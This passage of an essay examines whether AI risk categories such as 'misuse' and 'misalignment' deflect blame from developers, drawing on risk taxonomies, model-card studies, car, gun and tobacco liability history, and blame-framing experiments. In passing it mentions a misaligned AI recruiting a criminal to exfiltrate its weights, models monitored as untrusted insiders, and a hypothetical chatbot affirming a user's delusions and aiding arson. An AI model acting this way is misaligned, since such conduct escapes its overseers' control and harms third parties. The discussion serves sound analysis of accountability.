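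*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2006) contrasts two models of responsibility. A liability model assigns responsibility to the people whose wrongful acts caused a harm. Young's own "social connection" model assigns it to everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process, including people who did nothing blameworthy. Young lists five ways in which the social connection model differs: it doesn't isolate perpetrators, it judges background conditions that are otherwise taken for granted, it is concerned more with the future than the past, it treats responsibility as shared, and it requires people to act together to discharge that responsibility. Young meant the model to supplement ordinary blame, which still applies to people who do wrong.

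Under the model, company A has a duty to work with others to change the rules, even if its decision to rush was excusable. For example, it could support the higher liability that would make testing profitable. A's investors, engineers and customers share that duty, but those with more power to change the process have to do more. A's board therefore has a greater duty than someone who uses its chatbot to write birthday messages.

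Making everyone responsible and nobody to blame may let the powerful off lightly. A company that shaped the market can join its own customers in promising to do better. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* raises a similar objection about voters, arguing that Young's model plays down the American people's culpability for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the Iraq war. The objection is stronger for a company with lobbyists, which has far more influence over the rules than any one voter.

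The philosopher Maeve McKeown has tried to repair this weakness in her book *With Power Comes Responsibility*, which keeps much of Young's theory but adds a focus on power (*Structural injustice in contemporary political theory*, 2024). She agrees with Young that blaming ordinary individuals is inappropriate, because their contributions are "inadvertent or the product of social duress" (quoted in The Irish Times, 2024). But she distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice. It is pure if nobody has the power to correct it, avoidable if powerful agents could correct it but don't, and deliberate if they keep it going because they benefit. Her examples are climate change, homelessness and sweatshops.

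Companies can claim duress less easily than individuals can. In the model, A still makes $2 billion if it tests alone, so it is under pressure, but not like a worker who must take a bad job or go hungry. A legislature that understands the effect of 20% liability and leaves it in place is allowing an avoidable race. If A also pays lobbyists to keep liability at 20% because it expects to beat B, its part in the race is deliberate, and Young's model gives no reason to excuse it from ordinary blame.

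## What the authors of risk taxonomies say about responsibility

If labels such as "misuse" and "misalignment" move blame away from developers, the documents that define them should show signs of it. Four prominent taxonomies differ in their criteria for sorting risks and in their intended uses. They also differ in whether the developer appears as a source of danger, as the party guarding against it, or not at all.

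### Where the developer appears

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind group risks by the defences that would work against them, so they ask which actor, if any, intends harm. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system. Mistakes and structural risks have no adversary. The developer acts as the defender by testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to refuse harmful requests and guarding them against theft. The developer's intentions are also the standard for judging everyone else, since misuse and misalignment both mean harm that goes against those intentions. Harm that the developer intends fits none of the four categories, because mistakes also have consequences the developer did not intend and structural risks are harms that nobody intends. The paper mentions the managers who took concerns from people below them too lightly before the Challenger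 space shuttle disaster, but only as an analogy for an AI system that misuses the solutions to its own subproblems.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, sorts risks by type of cause to show where people could intervene. The causes are intentional (malicious use), environmental (an AI race), accidental (organisational risks) and internal (rogue AIs). The paper faults developers under organisational risks, where they may neglect safety research, let a model leak or suppress their employees' concerns. It treats the Challenger disaster as the kind of accident an AI company could have. In the AI race, competitors push developers to put profit before safety. One proposed remedy for malicious use would make developers legally liable for the damage their systems cause, even when someone else commits the crime. Only the section on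 rogue AIs is mainly technical.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) compiled *The AI Risk Repository* to give researchers, companies, regulators and auditors a common vocabulary. The latest version of their database, from March 2026, contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents. They sort each risk by the entity that causes it (a human, an AI system or "other"), by whether the outcome was intended, and by whether it occurs before or after deployment. Developers have no category of their own, because "human" covers an engineer who chooses poor training data as well as a customer who misuses the product. The team attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, but they recorded each cause as the original document presented it, so these figures describe how people write about AI risk. Developers do appear in a second list, which sorts risks by subject. It includes the risks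 that a race will lead developers to release unsafe systems and that people will introduce misaligned behaviour while designing a model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises scientific evidence for policymakers and makes no specific policy recommendations, so it is unlikely to assign blame. It sorts risks by how the harm comes about. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, malicious use means intentionally causing harm with AI, malfunctions occur when a system fails or operates outside its intended limits, and systemic risks are wider harms to society. None of the three categories is about how developers behave. At least one finding, relayed by the security company SOCRadar, does present developers as defenders. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models after tests couldn't rule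 out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

In the invented arson case, a company dropped some tests and its chatbot then helped a deluded man plan a fire. Two of the four taxonomies are meant for much larger disasters, but if they covered this case, the four would probably sort its events as follows.

| Event | Shah and colleagues | *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Slattery and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
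|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man asks for help with arson | Misuse | Malicious use | Human, intentional, after deployment | Malicious use |
| The chatbot agrees with his delusions | Misalignment | Rogue AIs (a flawed objective) | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Malfunctions |
| The company drops its tests | No category | Organisational risks and AI race | Human, unintentional, before deployment | No category |

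All four taxonomies have a category for the man and the chatbot, but only two have one for the dropped tests. In the repository, only 5% of risks fall there, with 3% caused by humans unintentionally before deployment and 2% caused by them intentionally at that stage. The most common combination, at 18%, is harm that humans cause intentionally after deployment. The 5% probably understates developers' own failings, because some careless launches may be among the risks with no clear timing. Still, Slattery and colleagues remark that human-caused risks before deployment get very little attention.

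### The authors' reply

Rohin Shah argued with Krueger about the word "accident", but neither Shah and colleagues, when they define their four areas, nor Slattery and colleagues discuss whether their categories protect developers from blame. What they write about the categories still provides a general reply to the critics, in three parts.

The categories sort risks by cause and remedy, not by who is to blame. Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because the two call for different defences. A company can restrict access to keep out dangerous users, but it has to treat a misaligned model as an untrusted insider, limiting what the model can reach and monitoring what it does. Neither defence implies anything about who should compensate the victims if it fails.

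Taxonomy authors can also say that their categories overlap by design. Shah and colleagues write that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". In one of their examples, a misaligned AI system recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its weights, and they would use defences against both misuse and misalignment. Causes from different categories can also form a chain. Competition might lead a company to spend less on information security, so that a model leaks and a fraudster gets it. On this view, people can call the fraud "misuse" and still criticise the company's security budget.

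The repository fits this part of the reply less well. Its list of subjects allows overlap, but its list of causes assigns each risk exactly one entity. If a careless company and a malicious customer cause a harm together, both count as "human". If the harm comes from people and an AI system interacting, it goes under "other", along with risks whose cause is unclear.

A developer can be responsible under every category. The fault may be weak safeguards in misuse, flawed training in misalignment, inadequate testing in mistakes, or joining the race in structural risk. The taxonomies mostly support this. Much of the DeepMind paper lists work for developers to do, which amounts to accepting a duty to prevent harm, though not a duty to pay for it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* goes further and proposes legal liability.

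The support is weakest for structural risk, which Shah and colleagues leave out of their plan. They do say better alignment techniques would help regulators, who could then require models to meet loosely worded standards. That help would be valuable, but it doesn't cover what a company does while a legislature is deciding whether to impose such standards.

### Second thoughts about "structural"

The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists risks with structural causes and notes where another label would also fit. It classifies the 2018 Uber crash as partly an accident, because the engineers had shown some incompetence. If pressure to publish leads researchers to release models that other people use for misinformation, the result is also misuse. The only purely structural example is a story in which competent, well-meaning people gradually hand control to AI systems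 because they would otherwise fall behind their competitors.

A commenter objected to describing the Uber crash simply as an accident, arguing that the engineers must have realised that disabling a brake would probably make the car less safe, and had chosen to put the car's image first. The post's author largely agreed, and then doubted whether the categories were useful at all. A risk could be called an accident if it is mostly due to incompetence, misuse if mostly due to malice, and structural if mostly due to incentives, but the author no longer knew what "mostly" meant and thought the scheme added "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". The author thought it was enough to remember that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture.

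This concedes less to the critics than it may seem. The author gave up sorting cases into categories but still wanted people to look for all three causes, and anyone who does that in every case will probably find the company's part in it. But the simpler list still doesn't answer the commenter's objection. Engineers who knowingly trade some safety for a better image are neither malicious nor exactly incompetent, and incentives explain their choice without settling whether they should have made it.

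### When a cause becomes a remedy

Choosing a remedy is different from assigning guilt, but it still assigns forward-looking responsibility because it means deciding who has to act. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards. However, they took the causes from the wording of their sources. Suppose a bank's software unfairly rejects loan applications from a minority. They would classify the cause as human if a source read "engineers chose unrepresentative data", but as AI if it read "the model discriminates against applicants". A regulator who followed their suggestion would therefore choose a different remedy for the same software depending on which document it had read.

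Technical standards would still bind developers, so the "AI" label wouldn't free them from responsibility. The "human" label may serve the public worse here. Training could teach an engineer to check data for bias, but it would do little to stop a head of product who understands why the tests matter and drops them anyway. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the split between humans and AI simplifies reality, and that many risks attributed to AI require people to act during design and development. They treat this as a limit on the accuracy of their scheme and don't consider who might benefit from it.

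The authors also can't control how other people use their terms. Shah and colleagues say that the areas overlap, but an executive who tells a parliamentary committee that a harm was "misuse" doesn't have to repeat that caveat. The authors' good intentions therefore excuse them but only partly justify the labels. The taxonomies don't show how often companies and officials use the labels as excuses.

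### What developers write about their own models

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on which risks developers choose to mention. The researchers collected 461,181 model cards, documents describing a model's uses and limits, from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the template's request for details unanswered. Another 1,465 had no real content either, mostly because they just pointed to a different card.

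The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the remaining cards and sort them by the repository's list of subjects. They compared the results with an earlier version of the repository, which represents researchers' views, and with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports.

| Kind of risk | Developers' model cards | Researchers' taxonomies | Recorded incidents |
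|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Most of what the developers wrote was about flaws in their own models. Bias and toxic content accounted for 44% of their mentions, and failures and limited abilities for 37%.

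Misuse comes up much less often in these documents than malicious use does in the incident records. This counts against the simplest version of the first charge, that developers habitually blame harm on misuse. Rao and colleagues see the gap as a blind spot, and suggest that developers find it hard to anticipate what people will do with a model. A blind spot is no credit to the developers, since a company that hasn't thought about fraud is unlikely to have built defences against it.

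The cards can also shift responsibility to users without mentioning misuse. Many advise against relying on the model for critical medical decisions or using it in place of a lawyer, and one warns of greater risk "if used irresponsibly". Some of this advice is useful, because the developer knows the model's limits better than the user does. But it is also the kind of appeal to careful users that Maitra and colleagues complain about, and counting how often developers mention malicious use would miss it.

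The study has other limits as an answer to the critics. Developers usually write a model card before anything has gone wrong, but the critics describe an excuse made afterwards. The sample leaves out companies' internal records, and the incident database depends on what journalists cover. Slow harms such as growing inequality rarely make the news, so the 4% in the table doesn't show that researchers worry about them too much. The study also didn't examine whom anyone blamed.

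### Leaving causes out

A taxonomy can avoid the dispute by sorting harms by the damage people suffer instead of by cause. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) do this in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. They used a database of more than 1,500 incidents and issues to identify nine types of harm, such as physical, psychological and financial, and divided these into 69 specific harms. In the arson case they would record bodily injury and property damage, whoever was at fault.

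Categories that describe harms without their causes can't shift blame, but they don't help anyone assign it either. Abercrombie and colleagues hope campaigners will use their categories to put pressure on culprits, who they say are typically a system's developers and operators, but campaigners would have to work out the causes themselves. The group may add causes later, but warns that this would require more interpretation than describing harms.

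In its ethical statement, the group calls taxonomies "political projects" because it worries that people will put effort into classifying harms and then do nothing to reduce them. It comes closer to the critics' view when it says that existing taxonomies tend to reflect the goals and biases of their creators. For that reason it took no money from large technology companies, but it doesn't apply the point to how a taxonomy assigns causes.

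The DeepMind paper seems to fit that suspicion, since a developer's own staff wrote a taxonomy in which the developer is never the adversary. A more innocent explanation is that engineers planning their own work will naturally list the threats they can do something about. Authorship can't be the whole explanation, because independent experts had full control over the content of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and its three categories don't include company conduct either. The omission is avoidable, since *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* has a category for organisational failure and some other taxonomies are built around accountability. Shah and colleagues concede that their list is incomplete, but they don't explain why it leaves out a developer's own recklessness or bad intent.

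## How the car, gun and tobacco industries blamed users

Makers of cars, guns and cigarettes have had most of a century to blame their users, while AI companies have had only a few years. Lawsuits and archives have since exposed much of what the older industries were doing. Their customers' behaviour did cause much of the harm, so these histories can show whether a company that blames its users can be partly right and still delay a safer product.

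### Inventing the jaywalker

*Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes American city streets around 1910 as places where children played and people crossed wherever they liked. Most people thought a motorist who drove faster than a horse-drawn carriage was solely responsible for the consequences. Traffic probably killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of those who died in cities were pedestrians.

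In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, over a tenth of the population, petitioned for a law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. Local car interests paid for a large campaign against the plan, and voters rejected it by a wide margin. Norton argues that the scare led the industry to push for a new idea of the street, as a place for motorists where pedestrians were responsible for their own safety.

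Motor clubs used city safety campaigns to spread an existing insult, "jaywalker." A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone too backward to know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place, and in one New York parade a Model T repeatedly bumped a clown from behind. In Los Angeles, a commission dominated by car interests hired a researcher to write a traffic code, which took effect in January 1925 and set fines for jaywalking. Police at first only blew whistles at offenders, because the local automobile club had found that people feared bystanders' laughter more than anything else. Other cities copied the code.

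The industry also changed how newspapers counted accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, gave papers blank forms for reporting crashes. It used the completed forms to decide who was at fault, then sent the papers its statistics along with safety advice. Before the first forms came back, its spokesman George Graham was already saying that pedestrians caused most accidents.

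By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that it had become fashionable to attribute 70% to 90% of accidents to jaywalking, and he suspected the car industry was behind the change. Norton counted 124 articles using the word in five large newspapers that year, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922. The timing fits Cobb's suspicion, but city safety campaigns were also popularizing the word in the same period. Norton's counts also don't measure whether readers blamed pedestrians more as a result. Researchers have since tested this with experiments on crash reports.

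Norton's history is relevant to the term "misuse" because nobody had settled what counted as misusing a street. By the standards of 1910, drivers misused the street even when they drove their cars as the makers intended. Twenty years later, pedestrians were considered the ones misusing it, though they crossed the road much as before. An AI developer can define misuse more easily, since it writes its own acceptable use policy and so decides alone what to forbid.

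### The second collision

The saying that the most dangerous part of driving is "the nut behind the wheel" also dates from the 1920s. According to *Corporate practices and health*, the car industry long avoided stricter rules by insisting that the problem was the driver, not the vehicle or the roads. It used this argument against rules on vehicle safety, seat belts and airbags.

Blaming drivers was probably not the only cause of the delay. A report for the U.S. Department of Transportation lists the obstacles that seat belts faced in 1955, including poor design, high cost, difficult installation, a lack of consistent standards and customers' misconceptions. Ford marketed its cars on safety in 1956, but Chevrolet outsold it that year. The Detroit Bureau recalls the joke that Ford had sold safety while Chevrolet sold cars. Congress held hearings in 1956 but passed no safety law for a decade.

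William Haddon and Ralph Nader broke the deadlock with arguments that held even if drivers were at fault. Haddon, a physician trained in epidemiology, treated crash injuries like a disease and looked for the easiest point to intervene, whoever was to blame. Nader, a lawyer, argued that most crashes contain two collisions. The car hits something, and then the driver hits the steering wheel or the dashboard, which causes most of the injuries. Even if the driver's mistake caused the first collision, the manufacturer had decided what the driver would hit in the second.

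Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965. General Motors had him investigated, and senators publicly rebuked the company for it. In September 1966 President Johnson signed a law requiring federal safety standards, which applied from the 1968 models onwards (Daugherty's account of Nader's campaign gives the date). Haddon became the first head of the new safety agency. Nader's book was only one reason the law passed. The encyclopedia entry *Automobile Safety* also credits a reforming administration, organised trial lawyers and widespread anger at defective cars.

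Courts also began to hold carmakers responsible for making cars safe in a collision. In 1966, a federal appeals court had ruled in *Evans v. General Motors* that carmakers had no such duty, because collisions aren't part of a car's intended purpose. Another appeals court rejected that view in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), because collisions are a predictable result of driving whether or not anyone intends them. Most states came to accept this doctrine, known as crashworthiness.

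The crashworthiness doctrine makes a manufacturer liable for the additional injury that a car's defective design causes in a crash, but not for the crash itself. Suppose a drunk driver hits a tree and suffers injuries that result in $200,000 in damages, and a steering column that collapsed on impact would have limited the damages to $50,000. The driver caused the crash, but the manufacturer may be liable for the other $150,000.

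### What the death rates can prove

Federal figures for road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles seem at first to vindicate the law:

| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Change since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 24 | – |
| 1966 | 5.5 | −77% |
| 2016 | 1.2 | −78% |

An article from The Nation, reposted in *Emphasis Mine for the Grotesquely Uninformed*, credits the safety agency with the later fall in the death rate and with saving more than 3.5 million lives. You get roughly that total if you assume that, without the agency, the rate would have stayed at its 1966 level for 50 years. But the rate had fallen just as steeply in the 45 years before the law, as roads, cars and medical care improved. The law's defenders can reply that this decline had already stopped, since the rate rose from about 5 to 5.5 in the first half of the 1960s. The law probably did save many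 lives, but comparing the rates before and after it can't show how many.

The writer Malcolm Gladwell thinks drivers matter more than cars for road safety. Taylor (2015) reports his estimate that, in an average year, a shortage of traffic police caused more deaths in Oregon alone than three notorious vehicle defects combined, including the Ford Pinto's fires. Gladwell also points to about 10,000 deaths a year from drunk driving or unworn seat belts. He is right that behaviour is a leading cause of road deaths, but seat belts are a poor example of the driver mattering more than the car, because drivers can only wear belts that the manufacturer has fitted.

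### A shield for gun makers

The slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" has long been associated with the National Rifle Association, the main American gun lobby. It means that the shooter is the only cause, and Congress wrote a similar idea into law in 2005.

Cities and victims had been suing manufacturers over shootings. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, now part of the U.S. Code, bans civil suits against makers and sellers over harm that results from the "criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun. It even required courts to dismiss suits already under way. The Act's statement of purpose mentions harm "solely caused" by such misuse, but the ban itself doesn't contain the word "solely". There are six exceptions:

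| A case can go ahead if | Main limit |
|---|---|
| The defendant has a conviction for knowingly supplying a gun for a serious crime | Only someone directly harmed can sue |
| A seller gave a gun to someone likely to misuse it, or was negligent by breaking a safety law | Covers sellers |
| A maker or seller knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns | The violation must be a proximate cause of the harm, meaning one close enough for the law to count |
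| The maker or seller broke a contract or warranty | Concerns the purchase of the gun |
| A defect caused injury during intended or foreseeable use | A deliberate criminal shooting counts as the sole proximate cause |
| The US Attorney General is enforcing federal gun laws | Private people can't use it |

The limit on defect claims matters most, because it protects gun makers from claims over misuse that a safer design might have prevented. Under ordinary product law, courts decide case by case whether a crime was likely enough that the maker should have guarded against it. For guns, Congress settled that question in advance. If a maker leaves out a lock that would have stopped a thief from firing the gun, the thief's victim can't use the defect exception, however predictable the theft was. Everytown Law's *Product Defect Exception* explains that the Act is unlikely to stop suits over guns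 that go off when someone drops or holsters them, since nobody has committed a crime.

Families of nine people killed in the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School got around the legal shield by arguing that Remington had marketed the rifle to civilians as a combat weapon, in breach of Connecticut's unfair trade practices law. The state's supreme court let that claim proceed in 2019 under the exception for marketing violations. Remington went bankrupt, and in 2022 its insurers agreed to pay the families $73 million. The families succeeded by accusing the company of its own wrongdoing, but no jury decided whether the advertising was illegal or contributed to the shooting.

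Mexico sued several gun makers under the same exception, accusing them of knowingly supplying dealers who sold to traffickers, refusing to add safeguards, and designing and advertising guns to appeal to drug cartels. A federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw it out. The Harvard Law Review's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) explains that the Court found Mexico had not identified specific crimes that the makers assisted. The Court also noted that the makers sold to distributors, not directly to the suspect dealers, and that lawful customers might like a military-looking gun too. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that failing to stop other people's crimes rarely counts as aiding those crimes.

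The Harvard article objects that lawyers can often describe the same conduct as action or inaction. A driver who hits someone because he didn't brake has driven badly, even though one could call that inaction. Likewise, a company that keeps supplying a suspect dealer can say it only failed to stop. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that Mexico had enough evidence about particular dealers.

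People on both sides found something to like in the ruling. In Bloomberg Law's *Gunmakers Shielded From Mexico Lawsuit, Supreme Court Rules*, the companies' lawyer was pleased that his client was "not legally responsible for criminals misusing that product". A lawyer at Giffords Law Center, which supports gun restrictions, said the industry had not won the broad immunity it wanted.

A bill drafted in the U.S. Senate (2026) would widen the firearms industry's protection from lawsuits. It would cover the "misuse, alteration, or modification" of guns and claims under "any theory of liability", expressly including those based on statutes. *Cornyn, Senate GOP Colleagues Introduce Bill to Increase Protections for Firearms Industry* (2026), from Senator John Cornyn's office, presents the bill as a defence against frivolous lawsuits.

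In a brief in Mexico's case, the U.S. House of Representatives defended gun makers' legal shield by arguing that Congress, not the courts, should regulate the industry. That argument is reasonable and doesn't depend on gun makers being blameless. But Congress excluded guns from the Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority in the 1970s, and no other federal agency sets general safety standards for the design of American-made guns. With most lawsuits blocked as well, the government has few ways to make a manufacturer consider a safer design. Blaming the user has done more to prevent regulation of guns than of cars or tobacco, and it continues.

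### Tobacco and the choice to smoke

Cigarette companies at first mostly denied that smoking was dangerous. Mejia, Dorfman and colleagues (2014), in *The origins of personal responsibility rhetoric in news coverage*, studied news reports from 1966 to 1991 and found that the industry began to talk regularly about smokers' personal responsibility in 1977. By the mid-1980s that argument dominated its public statements. The earlier denials may explain why governments did so little in the decade after the US Surgeon General's warning of 1964, but the personal responsibility argument can't, because the industry did not yet use it regularly.

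In *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation*, Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) found that tobacco companies rarely used the phrase "personal responsibility" and preferred "freedom of choice". The companies used this to mean the liberty to smoke in advertising and press statements, but in court they used it to argue that smokers who fell ill were solely to blame.

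Blaming smokers worked in court for decades. Daynard and Gottlieb write in *Casting blame on the tobacco victim* that tobacco companies won almost every suit by an individual smoker from the 1950s to the mid-1990s. Both worked on the smokers' side of this litigation, but they admit that the defence appeals to common sense, since every American packet carried a health warning. The law required these warnings to inform smokers, but they also gave the companies evidence that smokers knew the risk.

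Lawyers call this defence assumption of risk. It requires a person to have understood a specific danger and accepted it voluntarily. The tobacco companies had trouble with both requirements. They told juries that every smoker knew cigarettes were harmful, while telling the public that nobody had proved it. And a person addicted since the age of 13 had little choice about whether to keep smoking. An internal document from 1980, which Daynard and Gottlieb attribute to Philip Morris, records what company lawyers feared: "We can't defend continued smoking as a 'free choice' if the person was addicted."

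From 1994, smokers' lawyers began to obtain documents like this one, and two trials in 1996 suggest how much they mattered. In *Carter v. Brown & Williamson*, jurors saw evidence that the company had concealed what it knew about nicotine, and they found for the smoker even though his decision to smoke troubled them. The jury in *Rogers v. American Tobacco Company* did not see the same evidence and blamed the smoker. This contrast is what one would expect if the defence depended on hiding the company's own conduct from jurors, though two trials with different juries and smokers can't prove it.

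State governments avoided the question of choice by suing for the cost of treating sick smokers, since a company couldn't easily argue that a state had chosen to smoke. In 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to give up some kinds of advertising. Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, called the tobacco settlement "the most historic public health agreement in history", but Quinn (2012) notes in *Does Mass Product Tort Litigation Facilitate or Hinder Social Legislative Reform?* that scholars have argued ever since about how much good it did. Rabin (2008) credits public information, smoke-free laws and taxes more than litigation for the decline in smoking. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009.

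Smokers have continued to be blamed since then. *Tobacco industry messaging around harm* finds that two of the largest tobacco companies still stressed consumer choice between 2011 and 2021, by then to promote newer nicotine products. Some smokers agree with them. In *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation*, a focus group study, one says, "I can't blame the tobacco companies; it is still me." This view has some basis, since tens of millions of Americans have quit, which shows that smokers' decisions affect who gets ill. *Addiction Postulates and Legal Causation, or Who's in Charge, Person or Brain?* (2013) questions the claim, made for smokers in Florida lawsuits, that a diagnosis of addiction excuses them.

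But accepting that smokers made a choice doesn't settle what a government should do, because taxes and smoke-free laws can change behaviour without anyone deciding how much blame a smoker deserves. Companies benefit from the idea that people are responsible for their own habits because, as *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* points out, it makes taxes and other limits on those habits harder to justify.

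### Where AI is different

Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, so tobacco is a better comparison for a chatbot that makes people dependent on it than for one that helps a swindler. Guns are the closest comparison for AI used in crimes against third parties. Cars are probably the best comparison overall, because they are useful to nearly everyone and their makers can limit the damage when users make mistakes.

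A seat belt protects drunk and sober drivers alike in most kinds of collision. A general-purpose AI model has many more uses than a car, so no single safeguard protects as broadly. A fraud filter, for example, does nothing to prevent self-harm. Haddon's approach still applies to AI agents. A developer could make an agent wait before sending a large payment, or keep copies of files it deletes. Either measure would limit the damage whether the cause was a malicious user, a careless user or the agent itself.

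The federal car safety law came 43 years after Cincinnati's vote, and the tobacco settlement with 46 states came 34 years after the Surgeon General's warning. AI developers now replace their leading models within months, so a rule that specifies one safety technique could be out of date before it takes effect. But a company that hosts its model can correct it for every customer at once, while cars without the 1968 safety features stayed on the road for years.

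Regulators know much less about injuries from AI than about road deaths. They have no equivalent of deaths per mile, because incident databases rely heavily on news reports and nobody outside the companies can count the uses that ended well. This makes it hard to apply the reasoning behind crashworthiness. Suppose a fraudster swindles 60 people with an AI system and would have swindled 10 without it. A missing safeguard can be responsible for at most the other 50, but in real frauds the number who would have been swindled anyway is usually a guess. AI companies do have records of what their users asked and what their models answered. The tobacco cases suggest that who gets the blame could depend on such records, and the car industry's accident forms are a reason not to let companies alone interpret them.

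The biggest difference is that an AI model can refuse a request. A gun works the same for a burglar as for a hunter, and its maker has no part in the decision to fire. A hosted model receives each request and carries it out, so its developer will find it harder to argue that it merely failed to stop someone else's crime. The argument may still work in some courts. Kagan relied on a 2023 ruling that Twitter and other social media companies had not aided terrorists by failing to remove their accounts. Those companies also hosted their users, but they carried messages that terrorists had written, whereas an AI model writes the message itself.

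The speed governor proposed in Cincinnati was an early attempt to build a limit on misuse into a product, and it shows why such limits shouldn't be expected to do too much. It would have kept every driver to 25 miles per hour, including the careful ones. An AI model can be more selective, but it still refuses some honest users and helps some criminals who lie to it. Once a developer has published its model's weights, it can't enforce those refusals, just as a gun maker can't intervene after a sale. The developer can therefore most fairly be held responsible for deciding to publish the weights.

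## Experiments and surveys on how people assign blame

Researchers have tested whether the wording of a report changes whom readers blame. Their experiments have used reports of restaurant fires, car crashes and, more recently, harm from AI.

### Changing only the verb

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, wrote two accounts of the same accident at a restaurant. A diner, Mrs. Smith, stands up, her napkin lands on a candle, and the fire spreads to the tablecloth and the carpet. In the "agentive" version she "toppled the candle", while in the "non-agentive" version "the candle toppled".

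Among 236 Stanford students, those who read the agentive version rated her blame at 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.01 for the others. They also wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage, an average of $935 compared with $689.

In a second study, 179 students also learned how much blame an independent panel had given her. The agentive wording still raised the payment, from $578 to $731, but the panel's verdict had more than three times the effect. Students set an average of $426 when the panel gave her little blame and $974 when it gave her a lot.

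The third study used a widely known event, the 2004 Super Bowl halftime show, in which Justin Timberlake pulled off part of Janet Jackson's costume on live television. Fausey and Boroditsky asked 589 people to divide the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance. People who read that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice" gave him 39% of the blame, while those who read that "part of the bodice tore" gave him 30%, even though many participants also watched the video. The second group assigned almost all of the difference to chance. The wording had no effect on Jackson's share, or on the fines people set for her and for the broadcaster, CBS.

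This result supports Krueger's worry about "accident" better than it supports the charge against "misuse". Leaving out the person who acted made the event look more like bad luck, which is what Krueger thought the word "accident" would do. The charge against "misuse" is that it moves blame from one party to another, and the blame on CBS did not change. However, both versions described only Timberlake's actions, so neither gave readers a new reason to think about CBS.

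Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the restaurant studies in English with a large American sample and got the same results. With Croatian students, they found a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. Posavec, in *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, tried other accident stories and found that wording affected blame in only some of them and the penalty in none.

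Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether wording causes blame or the reverse. Fausey and Boroditsky found that London criminal trials between 1674 and 1913 ended in guilty verdicts in 76% of cases where the record contained "broke it", compared with 70% where it contained "it broke". Zhou, Smith and Lee, in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, found similar links between grammar and blame in over 22,000 online accounts of personal disputes. But witnesses may say "he broke it" because they already think he is guilty. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched someone cause damage and then described it, and those who thought the act was intentional used more agentive verbs. Similarly, a journalist who writes that "the model went rogue" may already blame the model, and the wording may also encourage readers to blame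 it.

### Crash reports and television news

News stories differ in what they include as well as in their verbs. In 2019 the transport researcher Tara Goddard and her colleagues published an experiment in which about 1,000 people read one of three reports of a driver hitting a pedestrian. One report focused on the pedestrian and another on the driver, while the third also put the crash in the context of other crashes. Readers of the first report blamed the pedestrian more, and the version with context increased support for making roads safer. The experiment took place a century after the jaywalking campaigns, but its results make it more plausible that the car industry changed whom people blamed by influencing crash reporting.

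The political scientist Shanto Iyengar had earlier compared "episodic" television news, which tells the story of one case, with "thematic" news about a wider pattern. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), he reported that viewers who saw a story about one poor person tended to hold poor people responsible for poverty, while those who saw a report on poverty as a national problem more often held society or the government responsible. The effect depended on the issue, and for unemployment the kind of story made little difference.

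Shah thought that "structural" suggests nobody was in the wrong, and Iyengar's findings are the closest evidence on that objection. Viewers of the thematic reports on poverty held the government responsible, rather than nobody, and the government is where Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to look. But the thematic reports also gave viewers different information, and a full report on a wider pattern may affect people differently from the single word "structural".

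### Describing an AI as an agent

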